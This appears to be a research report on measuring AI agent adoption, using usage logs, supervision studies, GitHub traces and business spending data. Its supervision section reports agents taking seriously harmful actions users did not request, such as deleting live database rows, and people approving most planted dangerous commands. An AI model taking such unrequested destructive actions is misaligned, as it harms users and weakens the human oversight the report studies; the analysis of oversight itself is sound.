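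Suppose a shop's support team starts its refund agent 200 times a week. The shop then connects the agent to its inbox so that it starts whenever a customer writes, and the staff now start it only ten times a week, for unusual cases. Logs of human activity would show a 95 percent fall in use, just as they would if the staff had found the agent useless and gone back to handling refunds themselves. An analyst using this method would see declining use in both cases and recommend encouraging people to return to the tool, which would be the wrong advice for the shop that had successfully automated the work.

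Even when a person starts the agent, the method may miss deep delegation. It treats a session as multi-step if it has at least 12 turns, but people need less conversation with an agent as they delegate more to it. If the method counts turns as OpenAI does, it would classify the 13-round chat about a blog post in Anthropic's data as multi-step, but not the Claude Code session that produced a post from a single prompt.

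Most of the AI companies' studies also leave out some or all agent work that runs without a person interacting with it. The runtime figures in the Codex study exclude turns that run as part of a batch script. The hours Anthropic reports for its own offices cover only interactive agents, as does its analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Microsoft's count is the exception because it includes any agent that completes a run by itself, but one run a month is enough to qualify.

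Usage logs would be more useful if they recorded how each run began, whether the agent finished the job, and whether a person checked the result. A shop could then see, for example, that its agent had completed 900 refunds in a week and that staff had started only ten of the runs. Without those records, the agents that work with the least human involvement are the most likely to be missing from the data.

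## How closely are deployed agents supervised?

A person seems to be involved in most of what deployed agents do, but there is much less evidence that the person checks the work carefully. A count of agents doesn't measure how closely they are supervised. A refund agent that issues payments by itself counts the same as one whose payments a clerk checks, though the first carries much more risk.

### A million tool calls

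The broadest evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents' independence. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents. It then used Claude to judge from each call and its context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, whether a person was involved, what safeguards applied and whether the action was reversible.

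By Claude's ratings, 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

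Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Most groups scored low for risk, but their autonomy scores varied more. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and many of the riskiest were probably security tests.

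Only 0.8 percent of calls were irreversible, but the share of jobs that include an irreversible action may be higher, because an agent usually takes many harmless steps before one that matters. If the average job took 50 calls, there would be 0.4 irreversible actions per job, so as many as two in five jobs could include one.

People were less involved in harder work. They were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

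### What the tool calls leave out

Claude's ratings probably overstate how often a person was involved. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, ratings of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but some calls rated as having human involvement had none. For example, when an agent moderates customers' comments, a comment can look like an instruction from a person supervising the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

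These figures are upper bounds only on the involvement that Anthropic can see. A customer's staff may review the agent's work later in the customer's own software, and Anthropic would have no record of it. Anthropic also cannot reliably tell real work from tests.

Anthropic samples individual calls, so its figures on human involvement also overrepresent long jobs. Suppose its records covered only a refund agent that runs without supervision and a coding agent that works with an engineer.

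| | Refund agent | Coding agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs per day | 1,000 | 80 | 1,080 |
| Tool calls per job | 4 | 200 | |
| Tool calls per day | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Person involved | No | Yes | 80% of calls, 7% of jobs |

A random sample of calls would show a person involved in 80 percent of them, although 93 percent of the jobs ran without anyone. Sampling calls can also understate human involvement. If a clerk approved every refund and the engineers left the coding agent alone, a person would be involved in 93 percent of jobs but only 20 percent of calls.

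Both effects may be present in the real data. Complex tasks presumably take more calls and have less human involvement, so counting calls would understate the share of jobs with a person involved. But coding jobs are also long, and if they involve a person more often than jobs like automated customer service do, counting calls would overstate that share. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

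### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic has fuller records for Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can follow each session from start to finish. It measured how long Claude worked in each turn before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product contributed as well as the models' abilities. The figure then fell somewhat from mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users may have brought different work. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same throughout, so the rise is evidence mainly about the most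 ambitious uses.

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around ten sessions.

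Experience may not explain all of this. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses give people a chance to step in even if they are not watching, but only when Claude recognizes that it should ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

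### Is anyone still checking?

Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent as users gain experience. On this reading, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

A less reassuring interpretation is that experienced users check less. Someone who has turned off approval requests can no longer refuse an action beforehand and has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention.

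That switch alone would struggle to explain the whole rise, however. Suppose interruptions depended only on whether automatic approval was on, and its share of turns went from 20 to 40 percent. To match the figures, users would have to interrupt 21 percent of automatic turns and 1 percent of the others:

- New users: 0.20 × 21 + 0.80 × 1 = 5 percent
- Experienced users: 0.40 × 21 + 0.60 × 1 = 9 percent

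Such a large difference seems unlikely, which suggests that something else changed too. That could be closer monitoring or, as Anthropic acknowledges, harder tasks.

Users make many interruptions for reasons other than catching mistakes. Claude classified 32 percent of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupted to give context or corrections in only about 3 percent of turns.

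Anthropic's own staff also intervened less over time, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have needed to intervene less because the agent had improved, so a fall in interventions isn't proof of careless supervision.

To tell the two interpretations apart, researchers would need to know how often people notice when an agent does something wrong. They could plant harmful actions in sessions and compare how often people catch them when approving each step versus watching an automatic run. Records of real sessions could also show whether interruptions tend to follow mistakes and how many mistakes nobody stopped.

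Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people refuse dangerous commands when an agent asks for approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

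The company gave the same commands to auto mode, in which software reviews each action in place of the user, and the software blocked 89 percent. People refused only six of the commands that the software allowed, so a person and the software working together would have missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 116 for the software alone.

The testers had less to lose than engineers working on their own company's systems, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agents work longer without stopping. But a catch rate this low is hard to dismiss, and records of real use are at least consistent with it. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, although most requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

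In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Several said they didn't always read the reasoning that agents displayed, because it took too long or there was too much of it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, offers two hypotheses for future research. The first is that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, which fits the fall from 17 to 5 percent. The second is that developers who watch and interrupt an agent review its requests less closely.

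The experiment therefore shows that people who stop approving each action are giving up a weak check. It didn't test whether they replace that check with a better one, because no participant watched an agent run on automatic approval.

There are some signs that people put their oversight effort into something other than approving single actions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Counts of approvals and interruptions largely miss the setting of limits and the review of results.

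Reviews of finished work can be superficial too. Some of the developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users of agents, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because flagged sessions are unusual and people who choose different modes may do different work.

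On August 14, 2026, the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Later rates of automatic approval are therefore hard to compare with those in the February study, when users had to turn on automatic approval themselves.

Auto mode also differs from having no checks, because the software blocks some actions and returns approval to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Future figures should separate sessions by whether a person, software, or neither approves actions. By the summer, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks bypassed.

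### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines supervision in terms of who made which decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, and Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

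A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A person who checked the work only between turns would have about four chances to review some forty actions. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt.

Claude took 12 actions per prompt when users were expert in the task and five when they were novices. This gives some support to the idea of active monitoring, since the longest runs tend to go to the people best able to judge the results, but it doesn't show that they actually judged them. The classifier also rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so users who checked more were more likely to be rated as experts.

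The 70 percent figure may overstate how much control people have. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analyzed data with a coding agent and then recommended a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

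More than half of them considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when justifying their choices. Since both options were defensible, they didn't necessarily choose badly. But a classifier might well attribute a decision to the person when the agent had largely settled it. This could happen often in Claude Code, because Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent in the February study).

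### What the builders of agents report

The people who build agents can describe controls that an AI company's records don't show. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, most deployed systems paused for a person within ten steps, and 47 percent ran for fewer than five. Among respondents who reported how they evaluate their agents' results, 74 percent relied on people, 52 percent used another language model as a judge, and 42 percent used fixed rules. Many combined these methods.

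Only 86 respondents had a deployed system, and because every question was optional, only 60 answered the one about steps and 31 the one about evaluation. Even if these respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points for the 47 percent figure and 15 for the 74 percent figure.

The 74 percent counted as relying on people could also include a team whose experts graded 200 sample answers before launch, even if nobody looked at the agent's work afterwards. The researchers' interviews show that people check results both during development and after an agent goes live.

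In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had fixed the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. In another case, the agent recommends how to respond to a technical fault and an engineer carries out the recommendation. Some teams have a second model score its confidence in each answer, then send the doubtful answers to experts along with a random sample of the rest. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

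Many of these controls limit what the agent can do, which reduces the harm from a mistake that nobody notices. An agent with read-only access to company systems can report inaccurate information about them, but it can't delete anything. Measuring supervision only by approvals would make this agent seem less controlled than one with full access and an inattentive approver.

Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents at a University of California, Berkeley summit on agents, through the university's online course, at an industry meetup, and on professional and social networks. They began recruiting interviewees from their own contacts at large technology companies. Teams that agree to describe their systems to outsiders may well have tighter controls than most. The answers date from April to November 2025, and the researchers present them as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed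 estimates of how common each practice is.

### A British question about checking

The DSIT telephone survey reached a much broader range of businesses, including 700 that used AI. Of these, 67 percent said they applied significant human input or checking to the AI's outputs or decisions, 17 percent said some, 10 percent a little, and 2 percent none.

This evidence covers AI in general, mostly tools that produce text. Of these businesses, 85 percent used language processing and text generation, and 7 percent used what they called agentic AI. If no business with agentic AI did more than a little checking, but 90 percent of the others did at least some, the overall figure would still be about 84 percent.

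Checking text is also easier than supervising an agent. An employee can read a drafted blog post before publishing it, but a refund agent may send the money before anyone checks the decision.

Even for text, the checks were mostly informal. In follow-up interviews, most businesses told DSIT that someone always reviewed AI outputs, usually the person who had used the tool. Only a few had a set procedure, typically a checklist. Some did no checking, including a large business that used ChatGPT to save time and saw no need for oversight.

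The answers also date from early 2025, so the 84 percent figure may not apply to agents in late 2026. A new survey would need to ask about agents' actions as well as their outputs. It could ask whether an agent can send money or change records before a person approves, who can stop it, what share of its completed jobs someone reviews, and how much staff time the reviews take.

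## What traces do coding agents leave in public software?

Coding agents leave traces in public software that outsiders can count without asking the developers or the companies that sell the agents. By April 2026, researchers could find such traces in more than a quarter of active open-source projects. The counts are good evidence of rapid growth. However, any single detection method can miss most of the agents' work, and open-source projects are a poor proxy for organizations.

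Most public code is on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and the history of changes to them. A commit is a saved set of changes, with an author's name, an email address and a short message. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the project's main version, and other developers can discuss it before accepting or rejecting it.

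### Four kinds of trace

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories on GitHub and similar sites for traces of coding agents and sorted the traces it found into four kinds.

| Trace | What it looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The agent commits under its own name and email address | OpenHands: 7,972 commits by December 2024 |
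| Signature in the commit message | A line naming the agent as co-author or generator | Claude Code credits Claude as co-author |
| Tag on the author's name | "(aider)" after the developer's name | Aider: 355 developers and 25,215 commits by December 2024 |
| Configuration file | A file of settings or instructions for the agent | GitHub Copilot: files in 92,276 projects by December 2024, but traces in under 0.5 percent of commits |

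CLAUDE.md is a typical configuration file. Claude Code reads it at the start of a session for instructions such as how to run the project's tests. Developers often share such files through the repository so that everyone's agent follows the same instructions.

The researchers found only four projects with an Aider configuration file, so a search for files alone would have missed nearly all of the agent's 25,215 commits.

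### A thirtyfold undercount

In data up to autumn 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Only 28,154 of them, or 3.3 percent, came from its bot account. Claude Code usually commits under the developer's own name and adds a line crediting Claude, so a search for the bot account alone misses most of its commits.

The exact ratio is uncertain because some matches are false. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that every bot-account match was genuine, but only about 78 percent of message-signature matches were, excluding one agent with a faulty search pattern. If the 78 percent rate applied to Claude Code, the true total would be about 670,000 commits and the undercount about 24-fold.

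The faulty pattern was for Replit, a service that builds apps. It matched four commits in the same data, only one of which was Replit's. After the researchers added another phrase that Replit puts in its messages, they found 312,705 commits.

### Commits and pull requests reveal different agents

Counting pull requests leads to very different findings from counting commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents.

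| Agent | Pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | Commits up to autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex has the most pull requests of any coding agent but almost no identifiable commits. This is because it usually submits its work as a pull request, and developers often "squash" the request when they accept it, which combines its commits into one and can erase the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly. Pull requests became part of its normal workflow only in late September 2025, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026).

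The table covers different periods, but the mismatch remains when the periods are the same. Over the same months, the search of pull requests missed 79 percent of the repositories where commits revealed Claude Code. The search of commits found 37 of the 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests.

The choice of method also affects what agents seem to be used for. Devin leaves many traces in both pull requests and commits. New features make up 45 percent of its pull requests but only 21 percent of its commits, while bug fixes make up 27 percent of its pull requests and 46 percent of its commits. A researcher who saw only one of these sources could badly misjudge what work people delegate to it.

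### Why the combined total is still too low

Even combined, the methods miss agent work that leaves no recognizable trace. Developers can switch off Claude Code's signature in its settings, and some instruct their agents never to sign. Others check the agent's code and commit it themselves.

Counting only commits that carry an agent's name can miss most of the commits agents make. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematical project whose developers know that AI sessions produced all 2,778 commits. Only 788 of them, or 28.4 percent, carried an agent's name. In the early months, the agents ran on the developers' own computers and committed under the developers' names by default. This is a single, unusual project, so its percentage can't be used to estimate the average.

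The census also lacks some public repositories and recent commits. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for Anthropic's standard signature address and found about 2.7 million commits, three times the census total for Claude Code. The true gap may be smaller, because GitHub's search counts are rough and can include false matches, and the census removes copied repositories.

*Agent or Human?* (2026) advises researchers to treat counts based on signatures as a lower bound. But these counts can also be too high. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that nobody verifies the signatures, so a person can name any agent as co-author, and a name that looks like an agent's may belong to a human. Even a genuine signature doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote.

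In projects with at least one commit that Khosravani and Mockus could attribute to an agent, such commits rose from 1.6 percent of the total in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. The share across all public code was therefore lower.

### What share of projects use agents?

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated coding agent adoption among projects with some sign of serious use. They selected GitHub repositories with at least 10 stars (a kind of bookmark), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and recent activity, and excluded copies of other projects. In February 2026, they searched 128,018 of these repositories for traces of about 50 agents.

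About 10 percent of the projects had an agent's configuration file. Another 2 percent had none but listed such files to be kept out of the shared repository, which suggests that someone had them on their own computer. The two groups total 15,467 projects, or 12.08 percent.

A further 12,951 projects had no trace of such files but did have commits or pull requests attributable to an agent. Adding them gives the low estimate below. For the high estimate, Robbes and colleagues noted that only 61.03 percent of the projects with file traces also had visible agent commits. They assumed that commits reveal the same share of users among projects without files:

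- Low: (15,467 + 12,951) / 128,018 = 22.2 percent
- High: (15,467 + 12,951 / 0.6103) / 128,018 = 28.7 percent

Both estimates count every project with a file trace as using an agent, but someone may have added a configuration file while briefly trying one out. For this reason, *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) requires a commit by an agent. Counting only projects with at least one visible agent commit lowers the rate to 17.5 percent.

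Robbes and colleagues think they more likely underestimated adoption than overestimated it, which seems right. Developers who keep configuration files out of a repository may well switch off signatures too, and then even the high estimate is too low.

The published estimates differ mainly because the researchers repeated the analysis as agents spread. The paper's abstract still gives the October 2025 range, while its main results are from February 2026. The follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), adds results from April.

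| Date of data | Projects | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 129,134 | 15.85% | 22.60% |
| February 21, 2026 | 128,018 | 22.20% | 28.66% |
| Early April 2026 | 127,670 | 26.46% | 32.89% |
| Early April 2026, new projects only | 12,794 | 71.83% | 76.15% |

The first three rows follow almost the same list of projects, drawn up in August 2025, so most of the rise probably comes from existing projects starting to use agents. But the figures could hardly have fallen, because a project that accepted one agent commit in June 2025 and none afterwards still counts as an adopter in April 2026.

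Many adopters use agents heavily. Among projects with configuration files, 21 percent of the older ones and 41 percent of the new ones showed agent involvement in more than a fifth of their April commits.

### Are most new projects built with agents?

Projects created after late August 2025 have an adoption rate about 2.7 times that of older projects, but the way the researchers selected projects may exaggerate the difference. To qualify, a new project needed 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within about seven months, and agents make both easier to reach.

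Suppose 300 out of 1,000 new projects use agents. If half of those reach the thresholds, but only a tenth of the other 700 do, the sample will contain 150 projects that use agents and 70 that don't, so measured adoption will be 68 percent when the true rate is 30 percent. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, though nobody has measured it. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, and the developers of such tools are especially likely to use agents themselves.

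Hidden agent work could have the opposite effect. The median commit classified as human added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly wrote so much more per commit, and suspect that many of the commits in the new projects were unsigned agent work. Their suspicion is reasonable, but people may also write larger commits when starting a project than when maintaining an old one.

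GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), gives more recent figures. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17 percent in March 2026 to more than 40 percent in September. There were 110 million of these agent-drafted pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, so the total number of pull requests must have grown about two and a half times. Because pull requests take so little effort to produce with an agent, the agent-drafted share can rise much faster than the share of developers or projects using agents.

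### When a change of habit looks like a change in use

Relying on one kind of trace can make a change in how a team works look like a change in how much it uses agents. Suppose a team's coding agent makes 200 signed commits a month. The team decides to review the agent's work more carefully, so it has the agent submit pull requests and squashes each one into a single unsigned commit. The count of signed commits would fall to zero even though the team was still using the agent.

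The census shows something similar for Aider. Its use appeared to peak in January 2025 and taper off by the middle of the year when measured by a prefix that only some users had in their commit messages. The count based on the tag on authors' names showed no such decline, with about 195,000 commits in the data up to autumn 2025 and 196,000 in the data from December 2025 to April 2026.

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues found further signs of this problem when they examined the 500 projects with the largest falls to zero in their share of agent commits. Half had added or changed an agent's configuration file after the fall. People who had given up on agents would have little reason to do that, so those projects had more likely stopped labeling the agents' commits.

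Totals can also mislead when they cover periods of different lengths. Devin's commit total fell by 54 percent between the last two sets of census data, but the earlier set covers about twelve months of its activity and the later one only five. Its monthly average rose slightly, from about 18,000 commits to 19,700.

### From projects to organizations

These studies count projects, not organizations. Microsoft alone had 938 repositories in the February data, while many others belong to individuals. Among new projects, one developer had more repositories with agent traces than Microsoft.

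Large organizations' projects were somewhat ahead at first. In February, 17.21 percent of repositories belonging to the top 20 organizations had traces of agent files, compared with 12.08 percent of all projects. Rates among these organizations ranged from 2 percent at the software company HashiCorp to 100 percent at ioBroker, an open-source home-automation project. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, was at 26 percent. Among new projects, adoption was about 60 percent in both groups, but that comparison is weak because the organizations had created few projects that qualified, only nine in Google's case.

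Most company code is in private repositories, which these searches can't reach. Robbes and colleagues expect use to be higher there because agents are expensive and employers can pay for them, while volunteers often have to use their own money. But strict security rules could hold some companies back, and public code can't show which effect is larger. In McKinsey's 2026 poll, 31 percent of respondents from large organizations reported scaling coding agents. That is close to the estimates for older GitHub projects, but the figures measure such different things that neither confirms the other.

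Public code also covers only software development. It contains no trace of an agent that handles refunds or invoices, and many organizations have no programmers. Public code is most useful for tracking when coding agents spread and for checking whether growth in AI companies' own usage records also appears in data outsiders can examine.

A company could apply the same methods to its private repositories and get a better answer, because it can require every agent to sign its work. That requirement would have to be in place from the start. *Agent or Human?* recommends that agents record their part in each commit as they make it, because later detection cannot recover a removed signature.

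## What do companies' spending and job advertisements reveal?

Payment records cover all kinds of businesses, including those that do not write public software, and they show that a few buyers account for most AI spending. They cannot be used to count the organizations that have deployed agents, because the same subscription often includes both a chatbot and an agent. Job advertisements are even weaker evidence, since a firm can buy an agent without hiring anyone to run it.

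### How Ramp turns payments into an adoption rate

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, bases its AI Index on card payments, invoices and bank transfers from more than 85,000 US firms. Its software identifies AI products from the merchant's name and the line items on each receipt or bill. A firm counts as an adopter in any month it pays for at least one AI product.

By this measure, 46.6 percent of Ramp's customers used AI in December 2025, according to Ramp's January 2026 edition. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that the rate reached 56.8 percent in October 2026. Some of that ten-point rise may not be real growth, because Ramp gained many customers during the year and changed how it identifies AI suppliers.

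A company with 5,000 staff counts as an adopter if it pays for one employee's $20 subscription. Among firms that pay for AI, the median spent $16.32 per employee in October, or $1,632 for a firm of 100 people. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by a market research firm, lists standard team seats for Claude at $20 a month and premium seats at $100. The 100-person firm could therefore buy basic access for 81 people or heavy use for 16 engineers, and it would count the same in the adoption rate either way.

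### Does the Census undercount?

When Ramp (2025) launched the index, it claimed that the US government was "vastly underreporting AI adoption". Ramp argued that the Census Bureau's old question, about AI used to produce goods or services, confused respondents and left out finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily. The Bureau's testing supported much of this. Some respondents first answered no, then described using AI in hiring or accounting when an interviewer asked follow-up questions.

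The Census Bureau's change of wording in November 2025 raised the Census rate from about 10 to about 18 percent, which closed about 8 points of a 37-point gap with Ramp's 46.6 percent. By the end of October 2026, the Census rate was 25.0 percent and the gap was still about 32 points.

Ramp's customers differ from other US firms, and the company is open about this. Most US firms are smaller than its typical customer, Ramp acknowledges, although software startups make up less than 10 percent of its active customers. Differences in size and industry do not explain much of the gap, however, because Ramp's rates are also far higher within each group. (The size classes may not match exactly.)

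| Group | Ramp, September 2026 | Census Bureau, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 50.0% | 21 to 23% (one to nine employees) |
| Large firms | 65.7% | 40.7% (250 or more employees) |
| Health care | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| All firms | 55.9% | 24.6% |

If all of Ramp's customers were small, its overall rate would fall only to about 50 percent. Changing the mix of industries would not close the gap with the Census figure either, because Ramp's lowest published rate for any sector, 33.0 percent for accommodation and food, is higher than the Census average for the whole economy.

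More likely, Ramp attracts unusual firms of every size and in every industry. Ramp describes its customers as high-growth and "tech-forward", and a firm that moves its accounts to a new financial platform may well be quick to try other software. If 25 percent of US firms pay for AI, and those firms are four times as likely as others to use Ramp, then 57 percent of Ramp's customers will pay for AI, which would match Ramp's October figure without any undercount by the Census.

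A fourfold difference is large, though, and the higher rates from surveys of executives suggest that the Census probably misses some use. Ramp was right about the old question, but its data don't show how far the new one undercounts. To support its 2025 claim that firms use AI "even if they tell the Census Bureau they aren't", Ramp would need answers and payments from the same firms, but it compared two different groups.

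Ramp's index also undercounts AI use because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. It probably missed many users of Google's Gemini, which businesses can use for free through their Google Workspace plans. Only 4.3 percent of Ramp's customers appeared to use Google's AI in December 2025. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, adds that the index leaves out AI built into other software. For example, if a shop's help-desk supplier adds a refund agent to its product at no extra charge, the shop's payments don't change.

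These omissions mean that the true rate among Ramp's customers is higher than the rate Ramp reports, so they don't explain why Ramp's rate is higher than the Census rate.

The same blog post opens by reporting that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, but its data cover only businesses that use Ramp. The series it plots is accurately named "Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Ramp Businesses".

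Short-term changes are a poor way to settle the dispute. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* contrasts a rise in Ramp's measure of AI adoption in summer 2025 with a fall in the Census rate from 9.3 to 8.4 percent. But a drop that small may not reflect a real decline in adoption.

A bank's records might be more representative, because nearly every business needs a bank account and few choose one for its technology. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* (2026) tracks payments to AI services from Chase's small-business accounts between 2019 and 2025. Like Ramp's data, it misses the use of free tools, but it is probably less skewed toward businesses that are unusually keen on technology.

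### Can payments separate agents from chatbots?

Payments only roughly separate AI agents from other AI tools. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the index now divides spending into subscriptions, coding agents, and tokens bought through programming interfaces. A payment for a specialist coding agent is good evidence that someone at the firm has access to one. The other two categories are ambiguous. A Claude subscription can include Claude Code as well as chat, and in September 2026 Anthropic began merging its office agent, Cowork, with ordinary chat. A firm that buys tokens could be running a refund agent, a chatbot, or a program that sorts documents.

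Spending by department helps a little in showing how agents are used. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. That fits the evidence from usage records and public code that coding is the main use of agents. Customer support's share was 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June, which Kharazian suggests may reflect customer service chatbots. The bills would look much the same whether those systems issue refunds or only answer questions.

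Another clue is firms' purchases of cached tokens, which Ramp treats as a proxy for agentic use. An agent usually resends the history of a job to the model at every step, and the provider can store, or cache, the repeated part and charge less for it. An agent that reads a long file and then makes 50 tool calls may therefore produce many cached tokens. But a chatbot that sends the same long instructions with every customer's question may also produce many, so the proxy is unreliable for classifying a single firm, though useful for comparing providers.

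Very heavy spending is a better sign of agent use. Among the tenth of paying firms that spend the most per employee, the median spent $801 per employee in October. Claude's most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month, so chat subscriptions alone are unlikely to explain that much spending. Half of this group, equal to 5 percent of paying firms or about 3 percent of all Ramp customers, spent at least the median amount. These firms almost certainly run agents or have built AI into their own products.

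The second possibility matters a lot for interpreting the figure. A ten-person startup that sells an AI tutoring app pays for every question its users ask, so it can spend thousands of dollars per employee even if no one on its staff uses an agent. Kharazian describes the top 1 percent of spenders, whose median was $10,200 per employee in October, as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Some of these companies are probably paying for their customers' use of AI.

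Data on spending with the main model companies can miss agents sold as specialist products. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) found that the largest AI contracts were often with other suppliers, including suppliers of customer service agents. Ramp can identify these contracts from the supplier's name and the bill, but the agent may still be months away from live use when the contract is signed.

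### Do agents work on Sundays?

If agents worked around the clock without people, businesses' use of AI should be fairly even across the week. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) tests this with records of token use. Perfectly even use would put 14.3 percent of weekly tokens on Sunday. Sunday's actual share fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5 percent share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

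The result is good evidence against the idea that most business AI already runs nonstop. But it leaves room for a sizable minority that does. Suppose staff do only 4 percent of their own AI work on Sundays, while autonomous agents run evenly all week. A Sunday share of 6.3 percent would then mean that autonomous agents used 22 percent of the tokens:

0.22 × 14.3 + 0.78 × 4.0 = 6.3 percent

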